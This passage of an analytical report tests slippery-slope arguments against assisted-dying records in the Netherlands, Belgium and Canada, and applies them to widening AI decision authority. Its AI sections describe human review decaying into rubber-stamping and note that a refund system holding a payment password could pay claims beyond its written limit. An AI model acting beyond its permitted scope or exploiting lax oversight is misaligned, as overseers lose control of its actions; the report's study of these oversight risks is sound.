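# Do limits on what AI systems may decide erode over time? Evidence from assisted dying law and from AI delegation

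## What a slippery slope argument claims and how to test one

A slippery slope argument is an argument against a step that may be acceptable in itself, on the ground that it makes a later, unacceptable step more likely. Opponents of assisted dying, in which a doctor helps a patient die at the patient's request, have used it for decades. People who oppose giving AI systems authority over high-stakes decisions now use it too. Both groups worry that a legislature or a company will allow a narrow practice under certain rules and then loosen those rules step by step.

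Whether limits erode over time is largely a question of fact. Assisted dying law has a long record to examine, while AI delegation has only a few years of history. One can learn from the older record without settling whether assisted dying should be legal, but only after deciding what would count as erosion.

### The form of the argument

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, broadly defines a slippery slope as any case where a decision A, which someone finds appealing, materially raises the probability that other people will bring about a decision B, which that person opposes. The voters, judges and legislators who decide later are a different group, and they may choose to draw the line somewhere else even if the line between A and B is perfectly clear. This is Volokh's answer to the common retort that if we can draw a line today, we can draw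 it again tomorrow.

A slippery slope argument needs two premises, that step A leads to step B and that B is bad. People often state the first and forget the second. BioEdge's *Is the 'slippery slope' just a big nothingburger?* reports the view of the bioethicist Stuart Chambers, who insists on both and holds that nobody has shown the extensions of assisted dying laws to be dangerous. But Chambers's causal test is too strict, because it requires one loosening of the law to lead inevitably to the next. If A raises the chance of B from 10% to 30%, and B is bad enough, that is a reason to hesitate over A. It may not be a sufficient reason, because A has benefits of its own and refusing it can provoke a backlash that brings B anyway.

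The causal premise comes in two versions. In the logical version, the reasons that justify A also justify B, so anyone who accepts A has no principled place to stop. In the empirical version, A makes B more likely in practice, whether or not the same reasons support both. The legal scholar Emily Jackson describes the typical empirical argument as one about habit, in which the next step seems less of a problem once an activity becomes routine. Testing the logical version means examining reasons, while testing the empirical version means examining events. Both tests are needed because a legislature may ignore a sound logical link for decades, or quickly abandon a limit that philosophers find easy to defend.

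### How one step can lead to the next

Volokh's main contribution was to replace the slippery slope metaphor with a set of separate mechanisms, several of which work even if nobody changes their mind.

A first step can make a second more likely by lowering its cost. Volokh imagines a city that is considering video cameras on its street lamps. A fifth of voters want no cameras. Another fifth want cameras only if the police recycle the tapes and use no face recognition. The remaining three fifths want the full system, with archives and face recognition. But 30% of each pro-camera group would vote no because of the price, so a proposal for the full system gets 42% and fails. The modest system gets 56%, which Volokh assumes is enough. A few years later, with the cameras already paid for, a proposal to add the rest at no extra cost gets 60%, although no voter has changed their mind about surveillance.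 The moderates now have the outcome they liked least, and they cannot undo it, because the people who objected only to the price no longer have a reason to take the cameras down.

An intermediate rule may also strike people as unfair. Some voters oppose school vouchers but think that, once the state offers them, religious schools should get them on the same terms as secular ones. Volokh applies this to assisted dying. Once dying patients on life support are allowed to have the machines switched off, it seems harsh to refuse lethal drugs to someone equally ill who needs no machine. Once that person can have the drugs, it seems harsh to refuse them to a chronically ill patient who will suffer for longer.

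Fine distinctions also take effort to administer. If doctors may help only patients who have approved reasons for wanting to die, someone has to decide whether each patient's reasons are good enough. Doctors and judges who find such decisions disrespectful may, over time, stop applying the distinction.

A simpler mechanism is tolerance of small changes. Voters and journalists have limited time, and most would not bother to oppose a ban on one rare type of rifle. A series of such bans can therefore add up to a restriction they would have fought if someone had proposed it all at once.

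Laws can also change attitudes. People without a settled view often take something's being legal as evidence that it is all right. In 1979 the US Supreme Court let police record, without a warrant, the phone numbers a person dialled. When Congress debated internet tracking after the attacks of September 2001, both sides mostly argued over whether it resembled the phone case, and few asked whether the court had decided that case correctly. They also largely forgot one of the court's three reasons, that callers know the phone company records their numbers. That reason limited the permission, and it did not fit the internet. Volokh expects this effect to be strongest where the public has no strong feelings and the subject looks like one for experts, which describes many decisions about AI systems fairly well.

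A first step can create political momentum by changing legislators' guesses about how strong each side is. After the US House of Representatives passed a gun-control measure, the Brady Bill, in 1991, its supporters announced that the gun lobby had lost its power over Congress. Any legislator who believed them had less reason to fear voting for the next measure. A first step can also change how much power each side actually has. For example, legalising marijuana would create an industry with money to spend on lobbying for the right to advertise.

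Vague wording can also lead to a slippery slope. The economists Rizzo and Whitman (2003), in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, derive this from the ancient paradox of the heap: if taking one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap, then a single grain is a heap. Suppose every case has a score between 0 and 1, where 1 is the clearest case for permitting something and 0 the clearest case against, and officials treat two cases alike if their scores differ by less than 0.1. They permit a case at 0.95, then one at 0.9 because it is close to the precedent, then one at 0.85. Seventeen such steps take them from 0.95 to 0.1, a case they would have refused had it come first. They miss how different the last case is from the first because they compare each case only with the one before it. The same process can lead officials who start by refusing hopeless cases to refuse good ones.

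Rizzo and Whitman expect slippage to be more likely where decision-makers disagree about what a rule is for, where the rule's rationale uses vague terms, where the terms are clear but nobody has the information to apply them, and where the surrounding field puts few constraints on new theories. For example, "unbearable suffering" is vague, while "will die within six months" is clear but requires a doctor to guess. A common defence is a bright line, even an arbitrary one, such as an IQ score below which a court may not impose the death penalty. This helps with individual decisions, but a person who cannot get an exception can still ask for a new rule.

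Volokh admits that the analysis "cries out for empirical research" and that A can sometimes make B less likely. A list of mechanisms shows how a slide could happen, but not how often one does. With so many mechanisms to choose from, it is also easy to fit one to almost any change after the fact, so the useful evidence is what the people involved argued and did at the time.

Rizzo and Whitman distinguish the slippery slope argument from the slippery slope event. If enough people believe the argument, they may refuse step A, and the event never happens. The absence of the event is therefore weaker evidence against the argument than it first appears.

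### Keown's logical argument and the replies to it

The most developed logical slope in the assisted dying debate runs from voluntary euthanasia, where a doctor ends the life of a patient who asks for it, to non-voluntary euthanasia, where the patient lacks the capacity to ask. The legal scholar John Keown sets it out in full in *The Logical Link Between Voluntary and Non-Voluntary Euthanasia* (2022).

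Supporters of voluntary euthanasia appeal to two principles, respect for the patient's autonomy and beneficence, the doctor's duty to do the patient good. The usual proposals require both a request from the patient and a doctor's judgement that death would benefit that patient. But a doctor who can make this judgement about a patient who asks can also make it about one who has the same illness and pain but is unable to ask. Doctors already treat patients who cannot consent when treatment would help them, for example by performing a life-saving kidney operation. Keown (2021) writes in *Voluntary Euthanasia & Physician-assisted Suicide* that "the absence of autonomy does not cancel the duty of beneficence". Keown extends the reasoning from terminal to chronic illness, since the chronically ill may suffer for longer.

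Keown opposes legalisation, but a supporter could accept every step of the argument and conclude that the law should allow both practices.

The standard reply comes from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who holds that the patient's request and condition are each necessary and can be enough only together. Dworkin's analogy is that someone may destroy a painting Dworkin owns only if Dworkin agrees and the painting is not a great work of art. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voluntary Euthanasia* takes the same view of autonomy and well-being. Keown objects that Dworkin asserts the two-part test without defending it, and that the analogy fails because destroying a painting does not benefit its owner, whereas euthanasia is meant to benefit the patient.

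Dworkin's reply shows that a person can hold the narrow position without contradiction. But Keown is right that the position needs a reason why ending a life always requires consent when surgery can go ahead without it. A legislature that never worked out such a reason will struggle to defend the limit when the hard case arrives, and some legislatures may not have tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that supporters often favour narrow criteria on political grounds, because reform is most likely to succeed for the least disputed cases. Keown cites Booth Gardner, a former governor of Washington State, who backed a law for the terminally ill as "a first step" towards broader ones. Advocates who accept a limit for tactical reasons are unlikely to defend it later.

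Another reply accepts that the limits will move but denies that this is bad. In *Physician-Assisted Dying*, a lecture on slippery slopes, the philosopher Bonnie Steinbock (2025) points out that a departure from the original restrictions does not by itself show that anything has gone wrong. Steinbock recalls the US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia, who argued that if states could not criminalise homosexual acts, they would have no justification left for confining marriage to opposite-sex couples. Gay rights advocates agreed and welcomed the conclusion. On this view, an extension may correct a limit that was too strict, and good safeguards need not be the original ones. Steinbock still finds some signs from Canada worrying.

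Jackson defends regulation as the alternative to a ban. Britain allows parents to test embryos for serious genetic conditions but not for whatever they like, and few people think the only safe course was to forbid all testing. Refusing step A also harms people who are suffering intolerably and would qualify under any sensible rule. Keown answers that regulators can neither draft the safeguards precisely nor enforce them, because the laws rely largely on doctors to report their own conduct. Records can help settle this disagreement about how well regulation works.

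In this report, "widening" means any change that permits more cases or requires fewer checks, whether or not the change is justified. "Erosion" means widening without the reasons or evidence required under the original limit, or a check that stays on paper but stops working. For example, a legislature that shortens a waiting period after studying ten years of results is widening the law, while doctors who stop observing the waiting period are eroding it. A critic of the legislature has to argue that it judged badly, but a critic of the doctors only has to show that they ignored the waiting period.

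### Delegating a decision to an AI system

With AI, delegated decision authority may widen. This is permission for an AI system to make a decision that a person would otherwise make, with or without a person's approval. Suppose an online shop uses an AI system to handle refunds. At first the system drafts a decision on each claim, and an employee approves or rejects it. Some months later, the shop lets the system pay claims under $50 by itself. Later, the shop removes the $50 limit, and an employee checks a sample of the system's decisions every Friday.

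*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, stresses the difference between recommending an action and executing it. Letting a system execute actions removes a chance to review its decisions before they take effect. The paper also distinguishes what a system is allowed to do from what it is able to do. If the refund system has the password to the payment account, it can pay a $500 claim regardless of the written policy.

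None of this makes delegation harmful in itself. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) compares delegation with whatever happened before, and the shop's employees may have been slow and inconsistent. Limiting delegation could preserve those problems. Every limit on delegation has a drawback of this kind, much as Jackson says of limits on assisted dying.

### Four things that can change separately

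A safeguard is any rule or practice that limits who or what may decide, in which cases, and under whose review. People arguing about slippery slopes often treat safeguards as a single unit that either holds or fails, and don't distinguish them from the number of cases. It is better to track four things separately.

| What can change | In assisted dying | In the refund system |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility limits: which people, cases or actions fall within the permission | A requirement of terminal illness | A ceiling of $50 per claim |
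| Procedural safeguards: steps required in each permitted case | A second doctor's assessment, a waiting period | An employee's approval |
| Quality of oversight: how well anyone checks that people follow the rules, and stops or punishes breaches | A committee's review of doctors' reports | The Friday check of a sample |
| Number of cases | Assisted deaths per year | Refunds per week |

The scope of what is allowed and the safeguards on it can change independently. A single amendment may open a law to new groups of patients and add a waiting period for them. The shop may keep its $50 ceiling for years while the Friday check becomes cursory.

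Oversight is the hardest of the four to observe. According to BioEdge, Chambers treats the absence of prosecutions over the euthanasia of Dutch newborns as a sign that the safeguards work. Keown sees the rarity of prosecutions of Dutch doctors in general as a sign of impunity. Few prosecutions could mean few breaches or weak enforcement, so a low number is weak evidence for either unless someone has measured the breaches independently.

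Human review of AI systems, in which a person approves or checks every decision or a sample of them, has a similar weakness. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that if requests for verification arrive too often, overseers may start to approve them by rule of thumb, without real checking. The overseer then has nominal authority over the outcome but little control of it, and at worst is there mainly to take the blame. An outsider who read only the shop's policy would not see this change.

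The number of cases is the easiest measure to obtain, and both sides rely on it too heavily. Suppose 1,000 people a year meet a law's criteria. If 50 of them use it in the first year and 200 in the fifth, the total has quadrupled with no change in the rules or in how doctors apply them. Jackson argues that the first year's figure for assisted dying may be low because few patients know the option exists. Reporting can also change. *Assisted Suicide and Euthanasia in Mental Disorders* cites Dutch and Belgian studies that link the rise in assisted deaths to a fall in cases where doctors gave lethal drugs without explicit consent. On that account, some of the growth came from doctors bringing existing practice within the law. Steinbock adds that calling a number too high assumes some idea of the right number, and that the American figures, which are low, might be too low.

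Still, a steep rise is a reason to look further. Doctors could be interpreting the same legal text more generously each year, which would widen the practice without changing the law. Testing this requires knowing who the new patients are and how they compare with earlier ones.

Showing that a law caused a change also requires a baseline. Critics of Dutch law cite deaths without an explicit request, but Jackson replies that they cannot infer the effect of legalisation from such deaths without figures from before it, or from countries that keep the ban. Likewise, if care for the dying improved in Oregon after the state legalised assisted suicide, the law did not necessarily cause the improvement.

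To use a case history as evidence, we need to answer four questions. The first is which of the four things in the table changed. The second is who pushed for the change, because a court that extends a right, a company that wants lower costs and a tired employee who stops reading are different causes and need different remedies. The third is which mechanism was at work, with some sign of it from the time, such as a judge who reasoned from equal treatment or a regulator who complained that a distinction was unworkable. The fourth is whether anyone reversed a change. A slippery slope suggests movement in one direction only, so a cancelled extension or a restored check counts against it. Volokh asks for studies of places where a slide looked plausible but didn't happen. The evidence should include those places too, because a collection made up only of slides would seem to confirm the argument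 just because of how the cases were chosen.

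## The Netherlands and Belgium: open criteria and review after the fact

The Netherlands and Belgium both legalised euthanasia in 2002. A doctor in either country may end the life of a patient who asks for it, or supply drugs for the patient to take, which is assisted suicide. Neither law requires an adult patient to be dying. The doctor decides whether the patient meets broad criteria, and a committee reviews the doctor's report after the patient has died. If Rizzo and Whitman are right that vague terms invite slippage, we should see it in these two countries.

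### From court rulings to the 2002 Act

Dutch judges accepted euthanasia in some cases long before parliament did. In 1973 a court in Leeuwarden convicted a doctor, Truus Postma, of ending her mother's life at the mother's request, but gave her only a one-week suspended sentence. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled that a doctor could plead necessity, a defence for someone caught between conflicting duties. Here the duties were to obey the law against killing and to relieve a patient's unbearable suffering.

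This reasoning did not require the patient to be close to death or physically ill. In 1994 the Supreme Court considered the case of Boudewijn Chabot, a psychiatrist who had helped a physically healthy woman of 50 to die after she had lost both her sons. The court held that the severity of the suffering mattered, regardless of its cause. It still convicted Chabot because no independent colleague had examined the woman, but imposed no punishment.

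The government set up five Regional Euthanasia Review Committees in 1998. According to their *Annual Report* for 2023, one aim was to put some distance between doctors and the criminal law, so that more doctors would report their cases. The Termination of Life on Request and Assisted Suicide Act, in force since April 2002, then put the courts' conditions into statute. Euthanasia is still a crime, but a doctor who reports the death and has met six "due care" criteria is exempt from punishment. The doctor must be satisfied that the request is voluntary and well considered, and that the suffering is unbearable with no prospect of improvement. The doctor must inform the patient about their condition and outlook, and together they must conclude that no reasonable alternative exists. An independent doctor must see the patient and give a written opinion. The doctor must carry out the procedure with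 due medical care. Patients have no right to euthanasia, and any doctor may refuse.

The fourth official evaluation of the Act, *Vierde evaluatie Wet toetsing levensbeëindiging op verzoek en hulp bij zelfdoding* (Van der Heide, Legemaate, Onwuteaka-Philipsen and colleagues, 2023), explains that legislators deliberately left the criteria open to allow for changing views in society. They planned for some widening but did not say how much. Erosion is therefore hard to identify in the Dutch case, because almost any later change can be reconciled with the text.

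### Wider practice under the same text

The health lawyer André den Exter (2025), writing in Jotwell, observes that the Act was initially aimed at physical suffering and that its scope gradually extended to other kinds. This describes practice fairly, but the Chabot ruling had accepted psychiatric suffering eight years before the Act took effect. Psychiatric euthanasia was already legally possible, though few doctors performed it at first and more did later.

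The Act was harder to apply to patients with dementia. It allows people aged 16 or over to write a request in advance, in case they become unable to express their wishes. The due care criteria then apply "by analogy", but it was unclear what that meant. In 2016 a nursing-home doctor, Marinou Arends, relied on such a request to end the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia. The request was ambiguous about when the woman would want to die, and Arends did not tell her what was about to happen. A review committee found that Arends had broken the rules, and prosecutors brought the first criminal case under the Act.

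The trial court cleared Arends, and the Supreme Court upheld that outcome in April 2020. It ruled that a doctor may follow a written request from a patient with advanced dementia if the request covers that situation and the patient is suffering unbearably. If the request is unclear, the doctor may use other evidence of what the patient meant to interpret it. The doctor need not ask for confirmation from a patient who can no longer form a view. Van der Heide and colleagues found that the review committees have since given doctors more room to interpret written requests, for example by letting them discuss a request's meaning with relatives.

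The committees also relaxed their review of these cases. From 2017 they interviewed in person every doctor who had acted on an advance request. In 2023 they stopped doing so routinely. They explained this widening by saying that they now had enough experience to judge some cases from the file. They still discuss each case at a meeting and publish every finding. Very few doctors use the permission. The committees reviewed eight such deaths in 2023 and eleven in 2025.

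The government dealt with young children outside the Act, through a ministerial regulation that has covered those aged 1 to 11 since February 2024. An older arrangement covers newborns. The child must be suffering unbearably from an illness that will cause death in the foreseeable future, palliative care must be unable to give enough relief, and the parents must agree. A separate committee advises prosecutors on each case. The government expected five to ten cases a year.

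Children of that age cannot make a legally valid request, so the justification rests entirely on the doctor's duty to relieve suffering. Keown's logical argument predicts this extension. But the regulation is stricter than the adult law in one respect, since it requires that the child is dying.

Another proposed extension has failed so far. Some Dutch politicians want to allow assisted suicide for older people who feel that their life is "completed" but have no serious illness. In December 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that a doctor could not help such a person, an 86-year-old former senator, because the suffering must come mainly from a recognised medical condition. In 2016 ministers announced a plan to change this, and in 2020 a member of parliament introduced a bill for people over 75. Neither has become law. *Intentionally ending one's own life in the presence or absence of a medical condition*,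 a study of people who end their own lives, lists a classifiable condition as a prerequisite for a doctor's help. Public opinion has not moved steadily towards fewer limits either. Van der Heide and colleagues found that the share of Dutch citizens who would let family members assist in a suicide fell from 46% in 2016 to 26% in 2022.

However, the committees accept an accumulation of age-related conditions, such as failing sight, hearing and balance, as a medical basis for unbearable suffering. Doctors reported 475 such cases in 2025, up from 397 the year before, and 290 of these patients were 90 or older. Most people of that age have several such conditions, so the medical requirement probably excludes few of them, and eligibility depends mostly on whether the doctor judges the suffering to be unbearable.

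The committees' Euthanasia Code provides some evidence for the heap mechanism that Rizzo and Whitman describe, in which officials compare each case with the last one. The committees base the Code on their own earlier decisions and then use it to judge new cases. Van der Heide and colleagues observed a gradual shift in successive versions towards the patient's own experience of suffering. But the Code is public, so anyone can see the shift, and parliament could reverse it by amending the Act.

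### More deaths, and one category that fell

*Jaarverslag 2025*, the annual report of the Dutch euthanasia review committees (Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie), records 10,341 notifications for 2025, 3.8% more than in 2024 and 5.97% of all deaths in the country. Dementia was the main ground in 499 cases, up from 427, and all but seven of those patients were still competent to make the request. Psychiatric cases fell from 219 to 174. The committees ruled that doctors had failed to meet the criteria in seven cases.

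Surveys by Van der Heide and colleagues help to explain the rising total. Between 2015 and 2021, the share of deaths preceded by an explicit request fell from 8.4% to 8.0%. Doctors carried out 37% of requests in 2005, 55% in 2015 and 67% in 2021. The recent growth relative to all deaths therefore came from doctors carrying out a larger share of requests, not from more people asking. Part of the change may be organisational. The most common obstacle is that the patient dies before the doctor has reached a decision, and doctors may be completing the procedure faster.

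The range of patients has widened too. Cancer accounted for 84% of cases in 2005 and 62% in 2021. Doctors estimated that they had shortened the patient's life by more than six months in 3% of cases in 2010, 8% in 2015 and 19% in 2021.

After the 2015 survey, BioEdge reported Agnes van der Heide's concern that people may feel more inclined to ask for an assisted death as it becomes a more normal option. This is the habit mechanism from Jackson's description of the empirical slope. In the same report, the legal scholar Penney Lewis said the increase was to be expected as doctors gained confidence and more patients asked. The two explanations could both be true, and it is hard to tell from the figures how much each contributes.

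The drop in psychiatric cases counts against the view that numbers can only go up, and it was sharpest among the young. The health minister, Hermans (2026), in *Brief van de Minister van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport*, told parliament that cases among people under 30 fell from 30 to 19. No change in the Act forced this. The committees decline to speculate about the cause but mention that it could be chance. Doctors may also have become more cautious, since NL Times' *10,341 euthanasia deaths last year, up 3.8%; Fifth fewer mental health-related requests* (2026) links to a story about child psychiatrists who want a "not yet" approach for patients under 25. But a one-year drop doesn't establish a trend, and the 2025 total for psychiatric cases is still above the 138 of 2023.

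### Counting deaths without a request

The Netherlands has unusually good evidence on the slippery-slope claim that voluntary euthanasia leads to non-voluntary euthanasia, because researchers have asked doctors since 1990 about ending patients' lives without a request.

Statistics Netherlands (CBS) draws a sample of death certificates from August to November of the survey year, and the researchers send a questionnaire to the doctor who attended each death. They ask whether the death resulted from a drug that a doctor gave or supplied with the explicit purpose of hastening the end of life, and whether the patient had explicitly requested this. If the doctor answers yes to the first question and no to the second, the researchers classify the death as life-ending without explicit request. They avoid the word "euthanasia", which doctors understand in different ways. The questions have stayed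 the same since 1990, and researchers elsewhere have copied them. The review *International changes in end-of-life practices over time* found 22 comparable surveys that used or adapted the Dutch questionnaire.

| Dutch surveys, as reported by Van der Heide and colleagues | 1990 | 1995 | 2001 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia, % of all deaths | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 5.3 |
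| Life-ending without explicit request, % of all deaths | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Euthanasia and assisted suicide cases that doctors reported, % | 18 | 41 | 54 | 80 | 77 | 81 | 83 |

Euthanasia roughly tripled as a share of deaths, while life-ending without explicit request fell by more than half. If euthanasia had led to life-ending without such a request, the two should have risen together. The euthanasia rate fell in the first years after the Act and began its long rise only later.

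The latest estimate, 0.3% in 2021, is uncertain because it rests on nine deaths and only 29% of doctors responded, against 78% in 2015. CBS's *Deaths by medical end-of-life decision; age, cause of death* scales the nine deaths up to 517 nationwide. The researchers estimated that each patient lost less than a week of life. In some cases the doctor had discussed hastening death with the patient or knew of an earlier wish. In two cases, however, the doctor had consulted nobody.

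A stronger objection than the small sample is that doctors may have changed what they call the practice. Continuous deep sedation, in which a doctor keeps a dying patient unconscious until death, rose from 8% of deaths in 2005 to 23% in 2021. BioEdge raised the possibility that some doctors use it instead of ending life without a request. Van der Heide and colleagues describe a grey area between ending life and controlling symptoms, and the doctors in eight of the nine cases considered what they had done to be sedation or symptom control. But deaths in this grey area fell from 1.8% of all deaths in 2015 to 1.1% in 2021. In the 2021 survey, no doctor who used deep sedation gave hastening death as its purpose, compared with 2% in 2015. This evidence depends on doctors describing their intentions honestly, but a hidden increase large enough to reverse the trend would require a good deal of consistent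 misreporting.

The surveys also cannot show what Dutch doctors did before anyone tolerated euthanasia. Jackson asked for figures from before legalisation, and the surveys of 1990, 1995 and 2001 do predate the Act, but by 1990 the courts had accepted euthanasia for six years. The surveys can still show that life-ending without request did not grow as euthanasia became more common.

The Dutch rules moved towards patients who cannot ask, first newborns and then young children, much as the logical version of the slope argument predicts. But the measured frequency of ending life without a request went down, which does not fit the other version.

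### How a committee reviews a death

Review starts with the doctor, who must report the death to the municipal coroner. The coroner forwards a file containing the doctor's own account, the independent doctor's opinion, parts of the medical record and any written request. A secretary, who is a lawyer on the committees' staff, reads the file and decides whether it raises questions. In 2025 the secretaries decided that 95.29% of files raised none.

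Three people then judge the case: a lawyer, who chairs, a doctor and an ethicist. They read the simple files on a secure online system and can reclassify one if they see a problem, which they did 65 times in 2025. They discuss the rest at a meeting. Some cases always go to a meeting, including those involving psychiatric illness, advanced dementia or a minor. The committee may ask the doctor under review for more information, in writing or in person. Before finding against that doctor, it must hear them and show its draft to the members of all five regional committees. If it finds that the doctor met the criteria, the case is over. Otherwise, the file goes to the public prosecutor and the health inspectorate.

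The committee checks for itself whether the doctor informed the patient, consulted a colleague and carried out the procedure properly. The most contested criteria are that the request was voluntary, the suffering was unbearable and there was no alternative. On these, the committee asks only whether the doctor could reasonably have concluded that they were met.

The review process has become lighter as the caseload has grown. The secretaries classed 80% of files as raising no questions in 2017 and almost 96% in 2022. One reason is that in 2019 the committees moved patients with early dementia and undisputed competence into that category. In 2023 they introduced a shorter written finding for psychiatric cases in which the doctor, an independent psychiatrist and the consultant all agree.

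The committees had 54 members at the end of 2025. Three members read each file, so each member reads roughly 570 files a year. A staff shortage in 2024 left a backlog, and the secretariat cancelled all committee meetings for two months in 2025 to clear it. Such pressure can turn review into a formality, but there is no direct evidence that this has happened. The 65 reclassified files suggest that at least some members read carefully, and most members told Van der Heide and colleagues that they were satisfied with the quality of the reviews.

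The committees have tightened some checks as well. In 2025 they noticed that independent doctors often failed to speak with the patient alone, so they pressed the consultants' organisation to correct this. They found a breach in one case where the doctor who was to perform the euthanasia had sat in on the consultation. Since July 2025 they have applied a fixed time limit to the procedure, and a doctor who exceeds it automatically fails the due care test.

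### What review after death cannot catch

The obvious weakness is that the committees review a case only after the patient has died, so they can do nothing for a patient who should not have qualified. The only outside check beforehand is the independent doctor, whose opinion does not bind the doctor who asked for it. In several of the cases that the committees later judged careless, the doctor had gone ahead after the independent doctor disagreed.

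A second weakness is that the file comes largely from the doctor under review. One nursing-home physician told Van der Heide and colleagues that "if I don't write anything down, it doesn't exist", and called the review a paper exercise. A family doctor said that the committees can test only the form, because nobody else was present at the conversations with the patient. If a relative pressures a frail parent, the paperwork is unlikely to show it. A quarter of doctors said that patients had at times pressed them to grant a request, and a third said that relatives had.

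The committees also do not see requests that doctors refused, so they cannot tell whether a patient went from one doctor to another until someone agreed. The Euthanasia Expertise Centre takes on patients whose own doctor is unwilling or finds the case too difficult. Its doctors carried out 1,460 of the cases in 2025, including more than half of the psychiatric ones. The centre may be the only realistic route for a patient with a complicated illness and a nervous family doctor, but a critic would say it weakens the safeguard that a doctor's refusal provides.

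The surveys also give an independent measure of the deaths that doctors don't report, which few oversight systems have. In 2021 doctors reported an estimated 83% of cases. For 20 of the 22 unreported deaths in the sample, doctors said they had not regarded the act as ending a life. Only one doctor admitted that the case had not met the criteria. Deliberate concealment seems uncommon, though doctors who wanted to hide something might also have ignored the questionnaire.

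Punishment is rare. Between 2017 and 2022 the committees found breaches in 44 of 42,396 cases, about 0.1%. Prosecutors brought none of these to court, though they closed nine with conditions. The inspectorate filed one disciplinary complaint, which ended in a warning. The committees conclude that doctors generally act with great care, while Keown charges that doctors can break the rules with impunity. The surveys cannot settle this disagreement, because they measure whether doctors report cases, not whether the reported cases met the criteria.

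Defenders can fairly point out that the leniency encourages doctors to report cases. In 1990 doctors reported 18% of cases, and the authorities knew almost nothing about the rest. Many more doctors would presumably stay silent than do now if each report carried a serious risk of prosecution. Van der Heide and colleagues concluded that the Act still sufficiently achieves its aims of legal certainty, careful practice and openness.

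The alternative is to review requests in advance. In Italy, an ethics committee had to approve the first legal assisted suicide before it took place. Advance review could prevent a mistaken death, but it takes time that many patients do not have. In the Dutch survey for 2021, 59% of the requests that doctors did not carry out went unfulfilled because the patient died first.

### Belgium

Belgium passed its law in 2002 without the long series of court rulings that preceded the Dutch Act. The patient must have a serious and incurable condition caused by illness or accident, and constant, unbearable physical or mental suffering that nobody can relieve. The law also covers patients who are not near death, but with added safeguards. For them, the doctor must consult a second colleague, who must be a psychiatrist or a specialist in the illness, and at least a month must pass between the written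 request and the death.

In 2014 Belgium's parliament removed the age limit for minors who have the capacity to understand their decision, but set narrower criteria for them than for adults. A minor must be close to death and in physical suffering, a psychologist or child psychiatrist must confirm that the child understands, and the parents must consent. The national review commission recorded three cases in 2016 and 2017 combined, although critics had predicted many more child deaths. The extension was therefore a major legal change that has had little effect on the number of cases.

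The adult figures have grown much faster. Evangelical Focus' *Record number of deaths by euthanasia in Belgium and the Netherlands* (2026) reports that the commission counted 4,486 deaths in 2025, about 4% of all deaths in Belgium. The total was 235 in 2003 and rose by more than 12% in 2025. In 1,117 cases doctors did not expect the patient to die soon, up from 932 in 2024. Psychiatric conditions accounted for 1.6% of the total and combinations of several illnesses for 30%. A broad reading of "incurable" would have the most effect on cases involving several illnesses, as with the Dutch category of age-related conditions.

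Belgian researchers have used the Dutch survey method in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking north of the country. *Age-based disparities in end-of-life decisions in Belgium* reports that their questionnaire was identical in 1998 and 2007. Chambaere and colleagues (2015), in *Recent Trends in Euthanasia and Other End-of-Life Practices in Belgium*, put life-ending without explicit request at 3.2% of deaths in 1998, 1.5% in 2001, 1.8% in 2007 and 1.7% in 2013. The large fall came before the law, so the law did not cause it. But the rate stayed roughly level afterwards while euthanasia more than doubled between 2007 and 2013, which is again not what the classic slope claim predicts. The level is still a concern, because *Physician reports of medication use with explicit intention of hastening the end of life* gives European estimates between 0.06% and 1.50% of deaths, with Flanders the highest.

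Reporting was also much worse than in the Netherlands. Smets and colleagues (2010), in *Reporting of Euthanasia in Medical Practice in Flanders, Belgium*, estimated that doctors had reported only 53% of euthanasia cases in 2007. As in the Netherlands, most of the unreported cases involved doctors who did not consider their act euthanasia. Among those who did, 93% reported it. The unreported cases, which the commission therefore did not review, were handled less carefully. Doctors usually had no written request and were less likely to have consulted a colleague, and nurses gave the drugs in 41% of these cases, compared with none of the reported ones.

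Even when doctors reported a death, a flaw in the commission's design meant that a member could review their own case without the others knowing. Doctors submitted a form in two parts, one of which named the doctor and the patient. Members normally read only the anonymous part and opened the other if they had doubts. Half of the sixteen members are doctors, and some of them perform euthanasia. Sending a case to prosecutors takes a two-thirds majority, and the commission did so for the first time in 2015.

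The European Court of Human Rights examined this arrangement in *Mortier v. Belgium* in October 2022. Tom Mortier's mother, who had suffered from depression for about forty years, died by euthanasia in 2012, and he learned of it the next day. The doctor who performed it was co-chair of the commission that then approved it. When a member was involved in a case under review, the commission let that member decide whether to stay silent or step aside.

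The judges ruled unanimously that this did not make the review independent enough and that the criminal investigation after Mortier's complaint had taken too long, and that Belgium had violated the right to life on both counts. But by five votes to two, they found no violation in the Belgian law itself or in how the doctors had handled the mother's request. They accepted that a state may permit euthanasia for psychiatric suffering and review it after the fact, provided the reviewers are independent of the doctor whose case they are judging.

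## Canada: fast widening, then a planned extension cancelled

Canada legalised assisted dying in 2016, fourteen years after the Netherlands and Belgium, with a narrower law than either. By 2024 assisted deaths were about 5% of all deaths in the country, a share the Netherlands took almost two decades to reach under its Act. Vachon (2026) notes in *Canada's MAiD Regime Faces a Reckoning* that critics in Britain's recent debate pointed to Canada as evidence of how quickly eligibility can expand. But the Canadian government is now trying to cancel the next extension before it takes effect.

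Canadian law uses the term medical assistance in dying (MAID) for both euthanasia and assisted suicide. Doctors and nurse practitioners may provide MAID.

### The Carter ruling and the 2016 law

In February 2015 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled in *Carter v. Canada* that an absolute ban on assisted dying violated the constitutional right to life, liberty and security of the person in the Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The court ruled this way partly because the ban led some people to end their lives early, while they were still physically able. The plaintiffs included Gloria Taylor, who had the fatal nerve disease ALS, and relatives of Kay Carter, who had gone to Switzerland to die because of spinal stenosis, a painful condition that is not usually fatal.

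The court declared the ban invalid for competent adults who clearly consent and who have a grievous and irremediable condition that causes them intolerable suffering. It did not require the patient to be dying. It gave Parliament a year to write a new law, and later another four months.

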